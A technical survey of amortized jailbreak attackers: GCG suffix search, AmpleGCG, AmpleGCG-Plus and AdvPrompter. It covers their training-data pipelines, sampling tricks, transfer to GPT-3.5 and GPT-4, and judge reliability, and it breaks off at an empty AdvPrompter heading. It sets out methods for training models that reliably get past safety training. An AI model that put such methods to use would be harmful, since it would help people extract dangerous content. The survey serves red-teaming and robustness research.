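# Amortized attacker models: training a generator on the results of adversarial search

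## What an amortized attacker is and when it pays

An amortized attacker is a language model trained to write inputs that make another language model misbehave. It learns from the results of adversarial search, a procedure that looks for such inputs one at a time and can take minutes or hours to find each one. After training, the attacker writes a new attack in seconds. Testers use these models to look for weaknesses before a release, a practice called red teaming, and developers train on the attacks to make their models more resistant. Someone who wants the harmful output could also use the same attacker model to get it.

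An attacker has to overcome the model's safety training. Developers start with a model trained on a large part of the internet, including harmful material, and fine-tune it on human preferences between answers until it refuses harmful requests. This training makes refusal very likely after a harmful request and compliance unlikely, though seldom impossible. A jailbreak is an input that makes compliance likely again. In the form that researchers have studied most closely, the attacker leaves the request unchanged and appends an adversarial suffix, which is extra text (often gibberish) that raises the chance of compliance.

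### Searching from scratch

The reference point for this work is Greedy Coordinate Gradient, or GCG, a search attack from Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. GCG needs a number to push down. Write x for the request, q for the suffix, and y for a short agreeing opening to the reply, one that restates the request. The loss is

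L(x, q) = −log p(y | x, q),

the negative log-probability that the target model begins its reply with y. The probability of the opening is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes), so the loss is a sum with one term per token. It falls to zero as the agreeing opening becomes certain.

Zou and colleagues target only the opening of the answer, betting that a model which has begun by agreeing will usually carry on. A request has many possible answers, and fixing one in advance would tie the search to a text that the target model may be unlikely to produce. The opening also restates the request, because otherwise a suffix could lower the loss by changing the subject.

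A suffix of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 allows 10^100 combinations, too many to try. At each step, GCG uses the target model's gradients to estimate how much each possible single-token swap would lower the loss. It keeps the 256 most promising replacements at each position, draws 512 swaps at random from that pool, runs the target model on all 512 and adopts the one with the lowest loss. After 500 steps it has tried 256,000 suffixes. In 2023 this worked on 99 of 100 harmful requests against Vicuna-7B and on 56 of 100 against Llama-2-7B-Chat, both small open models of that year.

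All that computation produces one string for one request. A new request changes x and y, and with them the gradients, so the search starts again from a filler suffix. *AdvPrompter* (Paulus, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2024) puts the time for each new search at 20 minutes to several hours. No information passes from one search to the next, although all of them probe the same target model.

### Learning the answer instead

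The general remedy goes by the name of amortized optimization. To amortize is to spread a cost out, and here the cost is computation. Amos (2022), in *Tutorial on amortized optimization*, describes the setting as a family of problems that share an objective and differ in a context x. For attacks the context is the request, and the solution to each problem is the best suffix:

q*(x) = argmin_q L(x, q).

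A search approximates q*(x) from scratch for each request x. Amortization replaces the search with a model q_θ(x), with parameters θ, that maps a request directly to a suffix, in the hope that q_θ(x) ≈ q*(x). This can be much faster. In one of Amos's examples, a network trained on images of handwritten digits solves a batch of 1,024 problems in 0.4 milliseconds, while solving them from scratch to the same quality takes 8 seconds. But the method depends on the solutions sharing patterns that a model can learn, and it tends to work best when the range of contexts is not too wide. A generator trained against one target model on one sort of request may not work on other models or requests.

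One way to fit θ is imitation, which means running the search on many requests, storing what it finds, and training the map to reproduce the stored solutions. For numerical problems, this usually means minimizing the average squared distance between q_θ(x) and q*(x). For text, it means raising the probability of the stored suffixes, which is ordinary fine-tuning. Once the searches are over, imitation no longer needs the target model. It can fail when a problem has many good solutions, because a squared error pulls the prediction toward their average, which may not be a solution. A request surely has many suffixes that work. A language model largely avoids the averaging problem because it learns a distribution, from which it can sample one solution instead of blending several. But it still learns to produce suffixes that resemble past successes, and a suffix one token away from a success may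 fail completely.

The alternative is to train on the objective itself, minimizing the average of L(x, q_θ(x)) over requests. This requires no stored solutions and lets the generator learn any suffix that works, but training must keep querying the target model and can get stuck in a local optimum. Because text tokens are discrete, the gradient also cannot flow back through a written suffix into the generator, so training has to use reinforcement learning or another indirect method. AdvPrompter uses an indirect method, alternating between searching for better suffixes and fine-tuning on them, while AmpleGCG imitates filtered GCG output.

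### Precursors in images and time series

Amortized attackers predate jailbreaks. Adversarial examples for image classifiers are pictures with small alterations that cause a wrong label. Early methods for finding them optimized each picture separately. In *Adversarial Transformation Networks*, Baluja and Fischer (2017) trained a network to make the alteration in a single pass. They froze the target classifier and sent error signals back through it into the attacking network. This trained the attacker directly on the objective, which was possible because pixels, unlike tokens, are continuous. One such attacker made the classifier it had trained against assign handwritten digits to a chosen wrong class 82.5% of the time. On four other classifiers for the same task, the rate was between 7.7% and 28.9%, so the attacker had mostly learned the weaknesses of one network.

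A year later, *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced AdvGAN, which added a discriminator, a second network that penalizes pictures that look altered. AdvGAN produced 1,000 attacks in under a hundredth of a second, while an optimization method took more than three hours. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison leaves out the time spent training the generator.

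Baronov, Vorobev and colleagues (2026), in *GENADA*, tried both kinds of training on classifiers of time series, such as sensor readings. They compared the results with iFGSM, a search that takes ten small gradient steps per input. The best single-pass generators trained on the objective flipped more predictions than iFGSM in three of nine pairings of dataset and classifier, and fewer in the other six. For the imitation variant, they ran iFGSM once over the training set, cached the results, and trained a student network to match them. One student architecture beat iFGSM on two classifiers. This is consistent with their statement that a perfect student matches its teacher's success rate and cannot exceed it, because that limit applies only to a perfect copy. iFGSM does not find the best possible attack, so an imperfect copy can do better or worse. The students did best on the largest dataset,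 which has 613 training series, and the weaker students did substantially worse on the smallest, which has 50.

An attacker can also amortize one step of a search and keep the rest. In *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction*, Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues (2026) trained a linear model to predict the gradient from the target model's internal state, so the attacker can skip the compute-intensive backward pass. The attacks alter the numerical vectors that represent the input, not the text. Against Qwen3-4B, an open model from 2025, the success rate of a one-step attack fell from 12.6% to 6.8%, but attempts per second rose from 5.1 to 60.5, so successes per second rose from 0.65 to about 4.1. The faster attack is better for getting many successes but may be worse for succeeding on a particular input.

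### The break-even point

Simple arithmetic shows when training an attacker model is worth it. Let c_search be the cost of one attack by search, c_generate the cost of one attack by the trained model, and C_train the cost of training. For n attacks, searching costs n × c_search, and the attacker model costs C_train + n × c_generate. These are equal at

n* = C_train / (c_search − c_generate).

Suppose a search takes one hour on a graphics processor, the trained model takes two seconds, and training takes 500 processor-hours. Then the break-even point, n*, is just over 500 requests. For someone with 200 requests to test, searching uses less compute. A developer who wants 10,000 attacks as training data would need 10,000 processor-hours to search for them, but only about 506 to train the attacker model and generate them. If c_generate is not below c_search, training never saves compute.

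The formula makes the attacker model look more efficient than it is unless C_train includes the searches that produced its training data. If 400 of the 500 hours went on searches for 400 requests, the model must handle about 400 new requests to make up for the search time, plus enough to make up for the fitting time. The formula also assumes that the two kinds of attack are equally good. If the generator succeeds less often per attempt, more attempts can largely make up for this, since each takes only two seconds. Requests on which it never succeeds are a more serious problem, because more attempts don't help. The count of n may also start again when the developer of the target model releases a new version, if the old attacks stop working.

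One form of amortization needs no attacker model. Zou and colleagues also ran GCG on 25 requests at once, adding up the losses to find a single suffix for all of them. This universal suffix is the simplest kind of learned map, q_θ(x) = θ, which gives the same output for every input. The search serves as the training, and each later use only requires pasting in the string. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the universal suffix worked for 88% of the 25 training requests and 84% of 100 new ones, compared with 56% when GCG treated requests separately. Sharing information across requests seems to have helped the search. However, a universal suffix can't adapt to the request, and a fixed string is presumably easy to block once a developer has seen it. A trained generator also shares information across requests, but it can vary its output.

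### Counting successes over several attempts

Cheap attempts change what a success rate means. The attack success rate at k, or ASR@k, is the share of requests for which at least one of k attempts succeeds. If every attempt succeeds independently with probability p, all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

ASR@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

With p = 0.1, ten attempts give 65%.

Real attempts do not behave like this, partly because requests differ in difficulty. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability 0.2 on half of the requests and never succeeds on the rest. ASR@1 is still 10%, but ASR@10 is 45%, and ASR@k cannot exceed 50% however many attempts are made. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) models this variation by drawing each request's unknown success probability from a Beta distribution. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) assumes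 a log-normal distribution instead. In both cases, averaging over requests of unequal difficulty makes ASR@k rise more slowly than the formula predicts, often close to a power law in k.

In the 2023 GCG experiments, the suffixes tested against the March 2023 version of GPT-4 largely succeeded on the same requests. Three of them succeeded on 34.5%, 29.1% and 24.2% of requests. If those successes were independent, at least one of the three would have worked on 65%. The measured rate was 46.9%, even with a fourth suffix included.

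Repeated attempts can also be nearly identical. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) describes an experiment in which one arm sent the same encoded prompt a hundred times to a target model set to answer deterministically, so the attempts differed only through incidental variation in how the hardware batched them. The proposed check is to divide the number of distinct responses per request by the number of attempts. A trained generator can have a similar problem, mode collapse, in which its output narrows to a few kinds of attack and extra samples add little.

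### Who decides that an attack succeeded

Each of these rates depends on a judge, the rule or model that labels a response as harmful or not. The crudest judge is a keyword list. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) followed the GCG code in counting an attack as successful if the response contained none of about thirty phrases typical of refusals. This method is fast and easy to reproduce, but it only measures the absence of a refusal. A response can avoid every listed phrase and still be incoherent, off topic or too vague to help anyone. The method can also count an attack as failed when the response apologizes and then complies.

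An attack's measured success rate can depend heavily on how success is judged. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) tested an "attack" that just sent unchanged requests repeatedly. Its success rate was 100% according to a check for refusal phrases, 50% according to a stricter judge built on the language model Qwen3, and 42% according to an informal manual review.

Better judges are either classifiers trained for the task or general language models prompted to grade. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compared one classifier and three language-model judges with human labels on 596 responses. The classifier caught 97% of the harmful responses, but about one in six of those it flagged was harmless. The language-model judges were right 81% to 94% of the time when they flagged a response, but they caught only 6% to 65% of the harmful ones. The same set of responses can therefore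 yield very different success rates depending on the judge.

Such errors compound with k. If a judge wrongly flags 2% of harmless responses and its errors are independent, an attack that never works will have a reported success rate of 64% after 50 attempts per request. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found this effect in practice. In one comparison, an attack that relied on repeated sampling had the highest reported success rate but the lowest after a correction for the judge's precision. The paper suggests collecting several flagged responses per request instead of stopping at the first. Attacker models especially need this safeguard because they make hundreds of attempts that each use little compute. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) goes further, arguing that many published comparisons of success rates do not support the conclusions drawn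 from them because the rates measure different things.

### What the attacker can see, and what it spends

Attacks also differ in the access they need. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) distinguishes three levels. An attacker with access to the weights can compute gradients, which GCG requires. An attacker with access to probabilities can see the probability the target model assigns to each token, but not the model's internals. An attacker with text-only access sees only the replies, as customers of commercial chatbots usually do.

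Amortization complicates this scheme because the attacker model may need one level of access while it trains and another, or none, when it writes attacks. Xiao and colleagues called AdvGAN "semi-whitebox" because it needed the classifier's weights during training but not afterwards. Someone with text-only access to a target can train against an open model and rely on transfer, the success of an attack on a model it was not built against. Transfer is unreliable. The GCG suffixes had a combined success rate of 46.9% on GPT-4 but 2.1% on Claude 2, Anthropic's model of the same year.

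Most evaluations measure an attack's effort in queries, as if every query took the same amount of computation. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) counts arithmetic operations instead. Running a model with N parameters over L tokens takes about 2NL operations, and a backward pass takes about twice that. The paper adds up the operations of the target model, the judge and any helper model, and plots the share of requests broken against the running total. It also reports how many operations an attack needs to break half the requests. On the base version of Tulu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters and no safety training, GCG and a set of fixed prompt templates both broke every request within ten steps, but GCG needed 59.3 trillion operations to break half of them and the templates needed 9.2 trillion. Going from the smallest to the largest of three Qwen2.5 models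 multiplied the computation GCG needed by 20, and the computation the templates needed by less than three.

These results come from small open models and a budget of ten steps, compared with 500 in the original GCG, so they are weak evidence about a determined attacker. The same method of counting operations is still useful for the break-even formula. By the 2NL rule, one pass over 100 tokens of a 7-billion-parameter model takes 1.4 trillion operations. A full GCG run makes 256,000 such passes just to test its candidates. A generator of the same size that reads a request and writes a suffix within 100 tokens needs the equivalent of one pass. The generator's advantage in time is much smaller. Paulus and colleagues report one to two seconds per attack and a speed-up of about 800 times, probably in part because a search can test many candidates in parallel while a generator writes token by token.

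None of the three attacks that Ehghaghi and colleagues measured involved training a model beforehand, and their accounting doesn't include that step. A fair per-attack figure for an attacker model would include C_train / n, so whether the model is worth training depends on n, the number of attacks its owner ends up needing.

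## AmpleGCG: imitating filtered search results

In *AmpleGCG*, Liao and Sun (2024) trained a language model to write the kind of suffix that GCG finds. They first had to work out which suffixes from a GCG search were worth imitating. GCG scores hundreds of thousands of candidates for each request and returns only the one with the lowest loss, which turned out to be a poor way to choose.

### Why the lowest-loss suffix can fail

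To compare loss with success, Liao and Sun ran GCG on one random request against Llama-2-7B-Chat and checked which candidate suffixes during the search produced a harmful answer. Suffixes with a lower loss succeeded more often, but some with a very low loss failed, and many with a higher loss succeeded even though GCG discards them.

Liao and Sun attribute the failure of some low-loss suffixes to the first token of the reply. Each term of the loss is computed as if the target model had already written the earlier tokens of the agreeing opening. GCG supplies those tokens during the search, but in real use the model has to produce the first one itself. They found that in these failed cases, nearly every token of the opening except the first ranked at or near the top of the model's predictions. The model began with an apology instead, and the rest of its answer continued from there. Researchers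 call this mismatch between training and use exposure bias.

A suffix with a lower loss can be less likely to make the model comply, as a made-up example shows. Suppose the agreeing opening has ten tokens. With suffix A, the first token has a probability of 5% and each of the others 99%, which gives a loss of about 3.1. With suffix B, the first token has a probability of 60% and each of the others 70%, which gives a loss of about 3.7. GCG ranks A higher because its loss is lower. But if the model always writes its most probable token, B produces the whole opening, while A almost certainly produces something else, probably a refusal.

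This suggests giving the first few tokens more weight in the loss. Liao and Sun tried that, and the failures persisted. Work on a different model offers a possible reason. In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) made 1,200 GCG suffixes against Gemma2-2B-it, a small open model from Google. In some of the failed attacks, the model agreed to help and then refused anyway. When the researchers wrote the agreeing opening into the reply themselves, GCG suffixes still succeeded more often than a filler suffix, so a good suffix must do more than produce the first few words.

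Loss averaged over requests is also a poor guide for choosing universal suffixes. *Breadth Beats Depth* (Xiao, Wei et al., 2026) replaced one long GCG search with several short ones and continued the most promising. Two versions of the method differed only in how they picked the final suffix. Picking the one with the lowest average loss gave a success rate of 55.0% on Llama-2-7B-Chat. A rule that also considered how many requests had a low loss, and how high the worst losses were, gave 78.7%. That rule still relies on the loss, so the loss carries information about success, but much of that information is lost when it is reduced to a single average.

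Liao and Sun simply tried every candidate suffix. The lowest-loss suffix broke Llama-2-7B-Chat on 20% of 30 requests, while at least one candidate worked on 77%. The requests where at least one worked had an average of more than 12,000 distinct successful suffixes each. On Vicuna-7B, which has weaker safety training, trying every candidate raised the success rate from 93% to 100%, with about 46,000 successful suffixes per request.

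Some of this increase comes from making more attempts, since the 20% is the success rate for one attempt and the 77% is the rate for roughly 200,000. Repetition alone can produce a high rate. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 unmodified requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat 50 times each, with settings that make its answers vary a lot, and their judge flagged at least one answer for 83% of the requests. Many of those requests were not clearly harmful to begin with. In Liao and Sun's experiment the target model always gave its most probable answer, so repeating the same text would have gained nothing, but thousands of slightly different suffixes still gave it many chances to fail. Whether the increase comes from more attempts hardly matters for collecting training data, since the aim is to find as many working examples as possible.

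### Overgenerate, then filter

Liao and Sun call their procedure for building the training set overgenerate-then-filter. They began with 445 requests from AdvBench, the list of 520 harmful requests that Zou and colleagues published with GCG. For each request, they ran one search against Llama-2-7B-Chat and another against Vicuna-7B, and stored every candidate. They then sent the candidates to the target model and kept those whose answers passed two checks. The answer had to contain none of the refusal phrases on a keyword list, and it had to be rated harmful by Beaver-Cost, a classifier that reportedly agrees with humans 95% of the time.

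On 127 of the 445 requests, no candidate worked against Llama-2-7B-Chat. Liao and Sun dropped these and trained on the remaining 318. This makes the training set easier than the task, since it contains no examples for the requests on which the search failed. The 127 failures are also weak evidence that the judges did not often mistake plain refusals for successes. If they had, a search with so many candidates would have appeared to succeed on nearly every request.

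Candidates from the same step of GCG differ by only one token, so a training set could easily fill up with near-copies. To get more variety, Liao and Sun divided the range of losses into 100 intervals and drew from each in turn until they had 200 suffixes for a request or had run out. This led to about the same success rate on the validation requests as drawing at random.

The result was 58,111 pairs of request and suffix for Llama-2-7B-Chat. Liao and Sun then fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, the version without chat training, on these pairs. The training set was complete before fine-tuning began, so the method has no replay buffer and does not train the generator on its own output.

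How suffixes are drawn from the trained generator also affects the success rate. Random sampling produced many duplicates, a form of mode collapse. 1,000 samples contained only 208 distinct suffixes, and the success rate leveled off at 94%. Beam search, which keeps the most probable partial texts as it writes, reached 99% with 1,000 samples. Liao and Sun chose group beam search, which splits the partial texts into groups and penalizes a group for choosing the same token as another. It reached 99% with only 200 samples.

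However, beam search found an average of 142 working suffixes for each request it broke, compared with 38 for group beam search, both with 1,000 samples. Beam search stays with the most probable suffixes, which often work, but misses the unusual ones that a few requests need. A developer who wants many attacks to train on might therefore prefer beam search, while a tester who wants to know which requests can be broken at all should prefer group beam search.

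### The main test and its strongest baseline

Liao and Sun tested AmpleGCG on 100 AdvBench requests that were not in its training set, with Llama-2-7B-Chat as the target model. The times below are totals for all 100 requests on a single A100 GPU.

| Method | Suffixes tried per request | Requests broken | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG on each request, lowest loss | 1 | 1% | 122 hours |
| GCG on each request, all candidates | 192,000 | 16% | 122 hours |
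| Universal GCG, lowest loss | 1 | 39% | 6 hours |
| Universal GCG, best suffixes along the way | 257 | 94% | 6 hours |
| AmpleGCG | 50 | 83% | 50 seconds |
| AmpleGCG | 200 | 99% | 6 minutes |
| AmpleGCG | 1,000 | 100% | 35 minutes |

The test set puts request-by-request search at a heavy disadvantage in the comparison between 6 minutes and 122 hours. Liao and Sun picked 56 of the 100 requests from the 127 on which that search had already failed, so it could break at most the other 44. It broke 16 of those, or 36%, compared with at least 71% of the 445 requests in the collection stage. Chance is unlikely to explain such a large gap, and the paper gives no other reason for it.

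AmpleGCG broke 96% of the 56 hard requests with 100 samples and all of them with 1,000. Liao and Sun conclude that it has learned a mapping from requests to suffixes, which carries over to requests where the search failed. But the universal suffixes, which do not depend on the request, broke 80% of the same 56. These requests seem to be hard mainly for a search that starts from filler text and works on one request alone, since suffixes that have already worked elsewhere do much better.

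The results of Ben-Tov and colleagues suggest the same. They optimized each suffix for a single request and tried it on 741 others. Most suffixes worked on more than 2% of these, and the best worked on 20% to 60%. A varied collection of such suffixes might therefore include one that works for most requests, even if none were written for the request at hand. One could test how much it helps to match suffixes to requests by attaching the suffixes AmpleGCG writes for one request to a different request.

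The universal suffixes are therefore the baseline to beat, and on the main test AmpleGCG broke 99 requests to their 94. The best case for AmpleGCG is that the two methods differed on only five requests, all in its favor. Even then, if each of the five had been equally likely to favor either method, all five would have favored the same method one time in 16. The 94% also conflicts with the result on the hard requests. The universal suffixes reportedly broke 80% of those 56, or 45, so even if they also broke all 44 of the others, their total would be 89. One of the two figures must be wrong, and if it is the 94%, AmpleGCG led by at least ten requests.

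A test on MaliciousInstruct provides better evidence for the generator. This set contains 100 harmful requests, phrased as questions, and covers several topics missing from AdvBench. AmpleGCG succeeded on 99% of the requests with 200 samples, while 257 universal suffixes succeeded on 80%. Chance could not plausibly explain a difference of 19 requests, so the generator does seem to have an advantage over a fixed list, at least on unfamiliar requests.

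That advantage comes from the variety of AmpleGCG's suffixes. On the AdvBench test, about 30 of the 257 universal suffixes (12%) worked on a typical request, compared with 11 of AmpleGCG's 200 (between 5% and 6%). But AmpleGCG's suffixes differed more from each other and left fewer requests with no working suffix. The generator depends on having many attempts. *Iterative Self-Tuning LLMs for Enhanced Jailbreaking Capabilities* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports that it succeeds on 16% of requests against Llama-2 when it gets only one attempt.

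### What the training data cost

The 6 minutes do not include the searches that produced the training set. At 122 hours per 100 requests, searching on 445 requests would take about 543 hours on one A100. This estimate uses the search speed from the test, and the collection may have run faster or slower. The searches against Vicuna-7B, at 34 hours per 100 requests, would add about 151 hours.

Even this estimate probably leaves out the filtering. Liao and Sun report the same 122 hours for searching each request whether they used one suffix or all 192,000, so the figure seems to exclude testing the extra suffixes. Testing a suffix requires the target model to generate up to 100 tokens, which should take more computation than scoring the suffix's loss. Collecting the data against Llama-2-7B-Chat could therefore take more than twice the estimate.

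If one counts only the 543 hours, AmpleGCG takes less computation than per-request search after about 445 new requests. It always takes more than the universal suffixes, which need only 6 hours of search, about 1% of the 543, and no further computation to paste into a new request. The argument for the extra computation has to be that the generator breaks more requests, especially unfamiliar ones, and that a fixed suffix is easy to block, as Liao and Sun note. A developer who only wants to know whether a model is vulnerable to this kind of attack could reasonably start with the universal search.

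Developers can also block gibberish in general with a filter that rejects improbable text. Such a filter stopped every unmodified AmpleGCG suffix, but Liao and Sun found a modification that brought the success rate back to 80%.

### Transfer to other models

AmpleGCG transferred unevenly, even between small open models. With 100 samples per request, a generator trained on suffixes that worked against Llama-2-7B-Chat broke Vicuna-7B on 57% of requests and Mistral-7B-Instruct on 87%. A generator trained on suffixes that worked against Vicuna-7B broke Llama-2-7B-Chat on none. Liao and Sun suspect this is because Vicuna learned to refuse only by imitating ChatGPT's answers, while Llama-2-7B-Chat went through several rounds of red teaming and reinforcement learning. If so, training on suffixes that get past Vicuna's shallower safety training does little to help a generator attack more thoroughly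 trained models.

To attack OpenAI's models, whose weights are not public, Liao and Sun trained a generator on suffixes that had each worked on four open models: two sizes of Vicuna and two of Guanaco, another fine-tuned chat model. They tested it on 50 requests, with stricter judges and a manual check. With 200 samples per request, the generator succeeded on 92% of requests against the January 2024 version of GPT-3.5, but on only 6%, or three requests, against the June 2023 version of GPT-4. Doubling the number of samples raised the GPT-4 figure to 12%. A list of 140 universal suffixes from the same four open models succeeded on 56% of requests against GPT-3.5 and 2% against GPT-4.

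### AmpleGCG-Plus and the value of more data

In *AmpleGCG-Plus*, Kumar, Liao and colleagues (2024) later used the search candidates that Liao and Sun had released to study what makes a good training set. They varied the generator's starting weights (pretrained Llama-2-7B or random weights in the same architecture), its training data (the sample of up to 200 suffixes per request or every suffix that had passed the filter), and the filter (Beaver-Cost or a stricter classifier from HarmBench, a benchmark for red teaming). The success rates below are for 100 attempts per request against Llama-2-7B-Chat, with Beaver-Cost as the judge.

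| Starting weights | Filter | Training pairs | Requests broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Beaver-Cost | 58,111 | 78% |
| Random | Beaver-Cost | 6,636,586 | 74% |
| Pretrained | Beaver-Cost | 58,111 | 93% |
| Pretrained | Beaver-Cost | 6,636,586 | 96% |
| Pretrained | HarmBench | 5,050,116 | 99% |

Kumar and colleagues conclude that pretraining, more data and a stricter filter all help, but this is hard to judge because it is unclear how many requests their percentages are based on. They describe a validation set of 50 requests, yet they report 93% and 99%, and a single run on 50 requests can only give an even percentage. The figures may be averages over several runs, or some of the runs may have used the 100-request test set. The original AmpleGCG has the same design as the pretrained generator with 58,111 pairs, and its score on the test set with 100 attempts was also 93%.

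The differences at the top of the table are tiny, since the step from 96% to 99% is one or two requests out of 50, or three out of 100. If two generators differ on only three requests, and each is equally likely to favor either generator, all three will favor the same one a quarter of the time. A result of 96% on 100 requests is compatible with a true rate from about 90% to 98%, and the range is wider on 50 requests. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) repeats a warning from research on model evaluation that small tests yield wide intervals and unreliable comparisons. These intervals also leave out variation between training runs, and another run on the same data might differ by a few requests.

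The benefit of pretraining is still clear despite this, because it raised success by 15 points with the small training set and 22 with the large one. This is a little surprising, because the suffixes are mostly gibberish, and knowledge of ordinary language might seem useless or even harmful for producing them. Kumar and colleagues suggest that a pretrained model is better at grouping similar requests and so can match each group with the suffixes that work for it.

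The evidence on the amount of data is much weaker. Using all of it raised success by three points for the pretrained generator but lowered it by four for the one with random weights. Each generator also made three passes over its training set, so a generator trained on all the data received 114 times as many examples in total. Any gain could therefore come from longer training rather than the extra variety.

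The stricter filter removed almost a quarter of the pairs. The table implies a reduction of 1,586,470, but the paper's text gives 1,586,740, apparently with two digits swapped. Removing so much data did not visibly hurt the results, but the experiment could hardly have shown a benefit. A stricter filter is meant to remove suffixes whose answers only look harmful to Beaver-Cost, and Beaver-Cost also judged this experiment. If the generator had learned to produce such suffixes, Beaver-Cost would have counted them as successes.

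### What a stricter judge does to the scores

Kumar and colleagues give examples of these empty successes. In one, the suffix happened to look like computer code, and the target model explained what the code would do. Beaver-Cost counted this explanation as harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues warn that gibberish suffixes may be especially likely to cause such errors, because they can confuse the target model into answering a different question. If so, the same judge will exaggerate the success of GCG and methods derived from it more than that of plain-language attacks.

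For their main results, Kumar and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if both Beaver-Cost and the HarmBench classifier flagged the answer. The original AmpleGCG's scores on the 100-request test fell as follows.

| Attempts per request | AmpleGCG, Beaver-Cost only | AmpleGCG, both judges | AmpleGCG-Plus, both judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 93% | 81% | 90% |
| 200 | 99% | 90% | 95% |
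| 400 | 99% | 93% | 97% |

Under the stricter scoring, the 99% rate falls to 90%, and the rate on MaliciousInstruct becomes 91%. These rates are still high, but the universal suffixes would have to be scored the same way to show whether the generator's lead over them grows or shrinks.

AmpleGCG-Plus did better than AmpleGCG under both judges. Its largest gain was on MaliciousInstruct, from 79% to 96% with 100 attempts, which is too large to be due to chance. However, AmpleGCG-Plus changed both the amount of data and the filter, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed. The scoring also favors AmpleGCG-Plus, because one of the two judges was the HarmBench classifier that chose its training examples. A fairer test would use a judge that wasn't involved in training either generator.

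In *SALSA*, Rajput and Subramanyam (2026) reran AmpleGCG-Plus as a baseline for their own generator and used an OpenAI safety classifier as the judge. With 100 suffixes per request, AmpleGCG-Plus broke Llama-2-13B-Chat, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B on 99% to 100% of requests, so the high scores on older open models do not depend on the original pair of judges.

They also asked four researchers to rate answers from Mistral-7B to 20 requests, all of which the judge had counted as successes. On a scale from 1 to 5, the answers to AmpleGCG-Plus's attacks averaged 3.6 for relevance to the request and 3.8 for harmfulness. According to Rajput and Subramanyam, many of them dealt only loosely with the request or contained little usable detail. The sample is small and comes from the developers of a competing system, which scored higher. Still, like the earlier rescoring, it suggests that a success rate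 near 100% can include many answers that would not help anyone do harm.

Better training data improved transfer less. AmpleGCG-Plus jailbroke GPT-4 on six of 50 requests (12%) with 200 samples per request, compared with three (6%) for AmpleGCG. Adding a short fixed phrase to every suffix raised AmpleGCG-Plus to 11 requests but left AmpleGCG at three, a gap less likely to be due to chance. On GPT-4o, the two generators differed by only one request, at 18% and 16%.

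The choice of open models to search against may matter more than the rest of the method. When Rajput and Subramanyam trained AmpleGCG-Plus on suffixes from Llama-2-13B-Chat alone, it jailbroke GPT-4o on 1% of requests. Adding suffixes from Vicuna and Guanaco raised this to 22%. This reverses the pattern among open models, where a generator trained only on Vicuna suffixes was useless against Llama-2. No single source model seems to be best for every target.

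### The circuit-breaker test

Kumar and colleagues also tried AmpleGCG-Plus on a model with a defense called circuit breakers. This defense trains the model to divert the internal patterns that normally accompany harmful text, rather than to refuse, which disrupts the answer even if the model has already begun to comply. The researchers applied the defense to Llama-2-7B-Chat, using its inventors' published training code, and attacked the model with 200 suffixes per request. The generator had learned only from the undefended version of the model.

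The generator succeeded on none of the 100 test requests. In a later test on all 520 requests in AdvBench, it succeeded on ten. The two results are compatible, because if the ten successes were spread at random across the 520 requests, a set of 100 would contain none of them about one time in nine. But the full set includes the 318 requests that the generator trained on, so the ten successes may overstate how well it would do on new requests.

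Across those ten requests, 65 suffixes worked. Of these, 43 were new and 22 were copied from the training data. The generator had therefore memorized some of its examples, and some of these still worked on a model that they had not come from. Kumar and colleagues suspect, but do not test, that the new suffixes put the model into internal states that the defense was not trained on. A simpler possibility is that the judge wrongly counted at least some of the 65 as successes. The experiment involved 104,000 attempts, so a judge that wrongly flagged one answer in 1,600 would have produced 65 false successes.

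The defense reduced the success rate from well over 90% to about 2%, but only against a generator built for a different target, which is a fairly weak test. The main limitation is the fixed training set, because AmpleGCG-Plus could not learn from its failures against the defended model. Attackers that can adapt have done far better. *The Attacker Moves Second* describes one, trained by reinforcement learning, that succeeded on 100% of HarmBench requests against circuit breakers.

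## AdvPrompter: alternating search and training with a replay buffer

Researchers at Meta released AdvPrompter in April 2024 and published it at ICML in 2025. Unlike AmpleGCG, which learned from a fixed training set, AdvPrompter alternates between searching and training. It searches for suffixes that work on a batch of requests, fine-tunes the attacker model on the results, and then uses the improved attacker to guide the next search.

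### What the search tries to minimize

Paulus and colleagues wanted suffixes that read like ordinary text, since a filter for improbable text easily stops GCG's gibberish. Their search therefore minimizes a sum of two terms:

L(x, q) + λR(q | x).

The first term is essentially GCG's loss, which falls as the target model becomes more likely to open its reply by agreeing. The second term is the negative log-probability of the suffix according to a language model, which is low for ordinary prose and very high for gibberish. λ sets the weight of this second term.

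During the search, that language model is the attacker itself, which starts as the pretrained Llama-2-7B. At first, R favors the kind of text that Llama-2 learned to predict. Later, R also keeps the search close to suffixes that the attacker is already fairly likely to write, which should be the easiest for it to learn.

The usual measure of readability here is perplexity, which is higher for text that a language model predicts less well. GCG's suffixes scored around 100,000 and AdvPrompter's between 7 and 159, depending on the target model. Low perplexity doesn't guarantee good English, and many of the published examples drift off topic or stop mid-sentence, partly because the suffixes are limited to 30 tokens.

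The first term has a weakness that AdvPrompter shares with GCG. Zhu, Amos and colleagues (2024) argue in *AdvPrefix* that a fixed agreeing opening gives limited control over the rest of the answer, which can turn out incomplete. In slides from 2025, Paulus and colleagues mention two remedies: scoring the answers with a language-model judge, or searching for a better opening as well as a better suffix. They note that a judge's score provides no gradient. This should not be a problem for AdvPrompter, whose search uses no gradients, but having the target model write a full answer for every candidate would be slow.

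### A search that improves with the attacker

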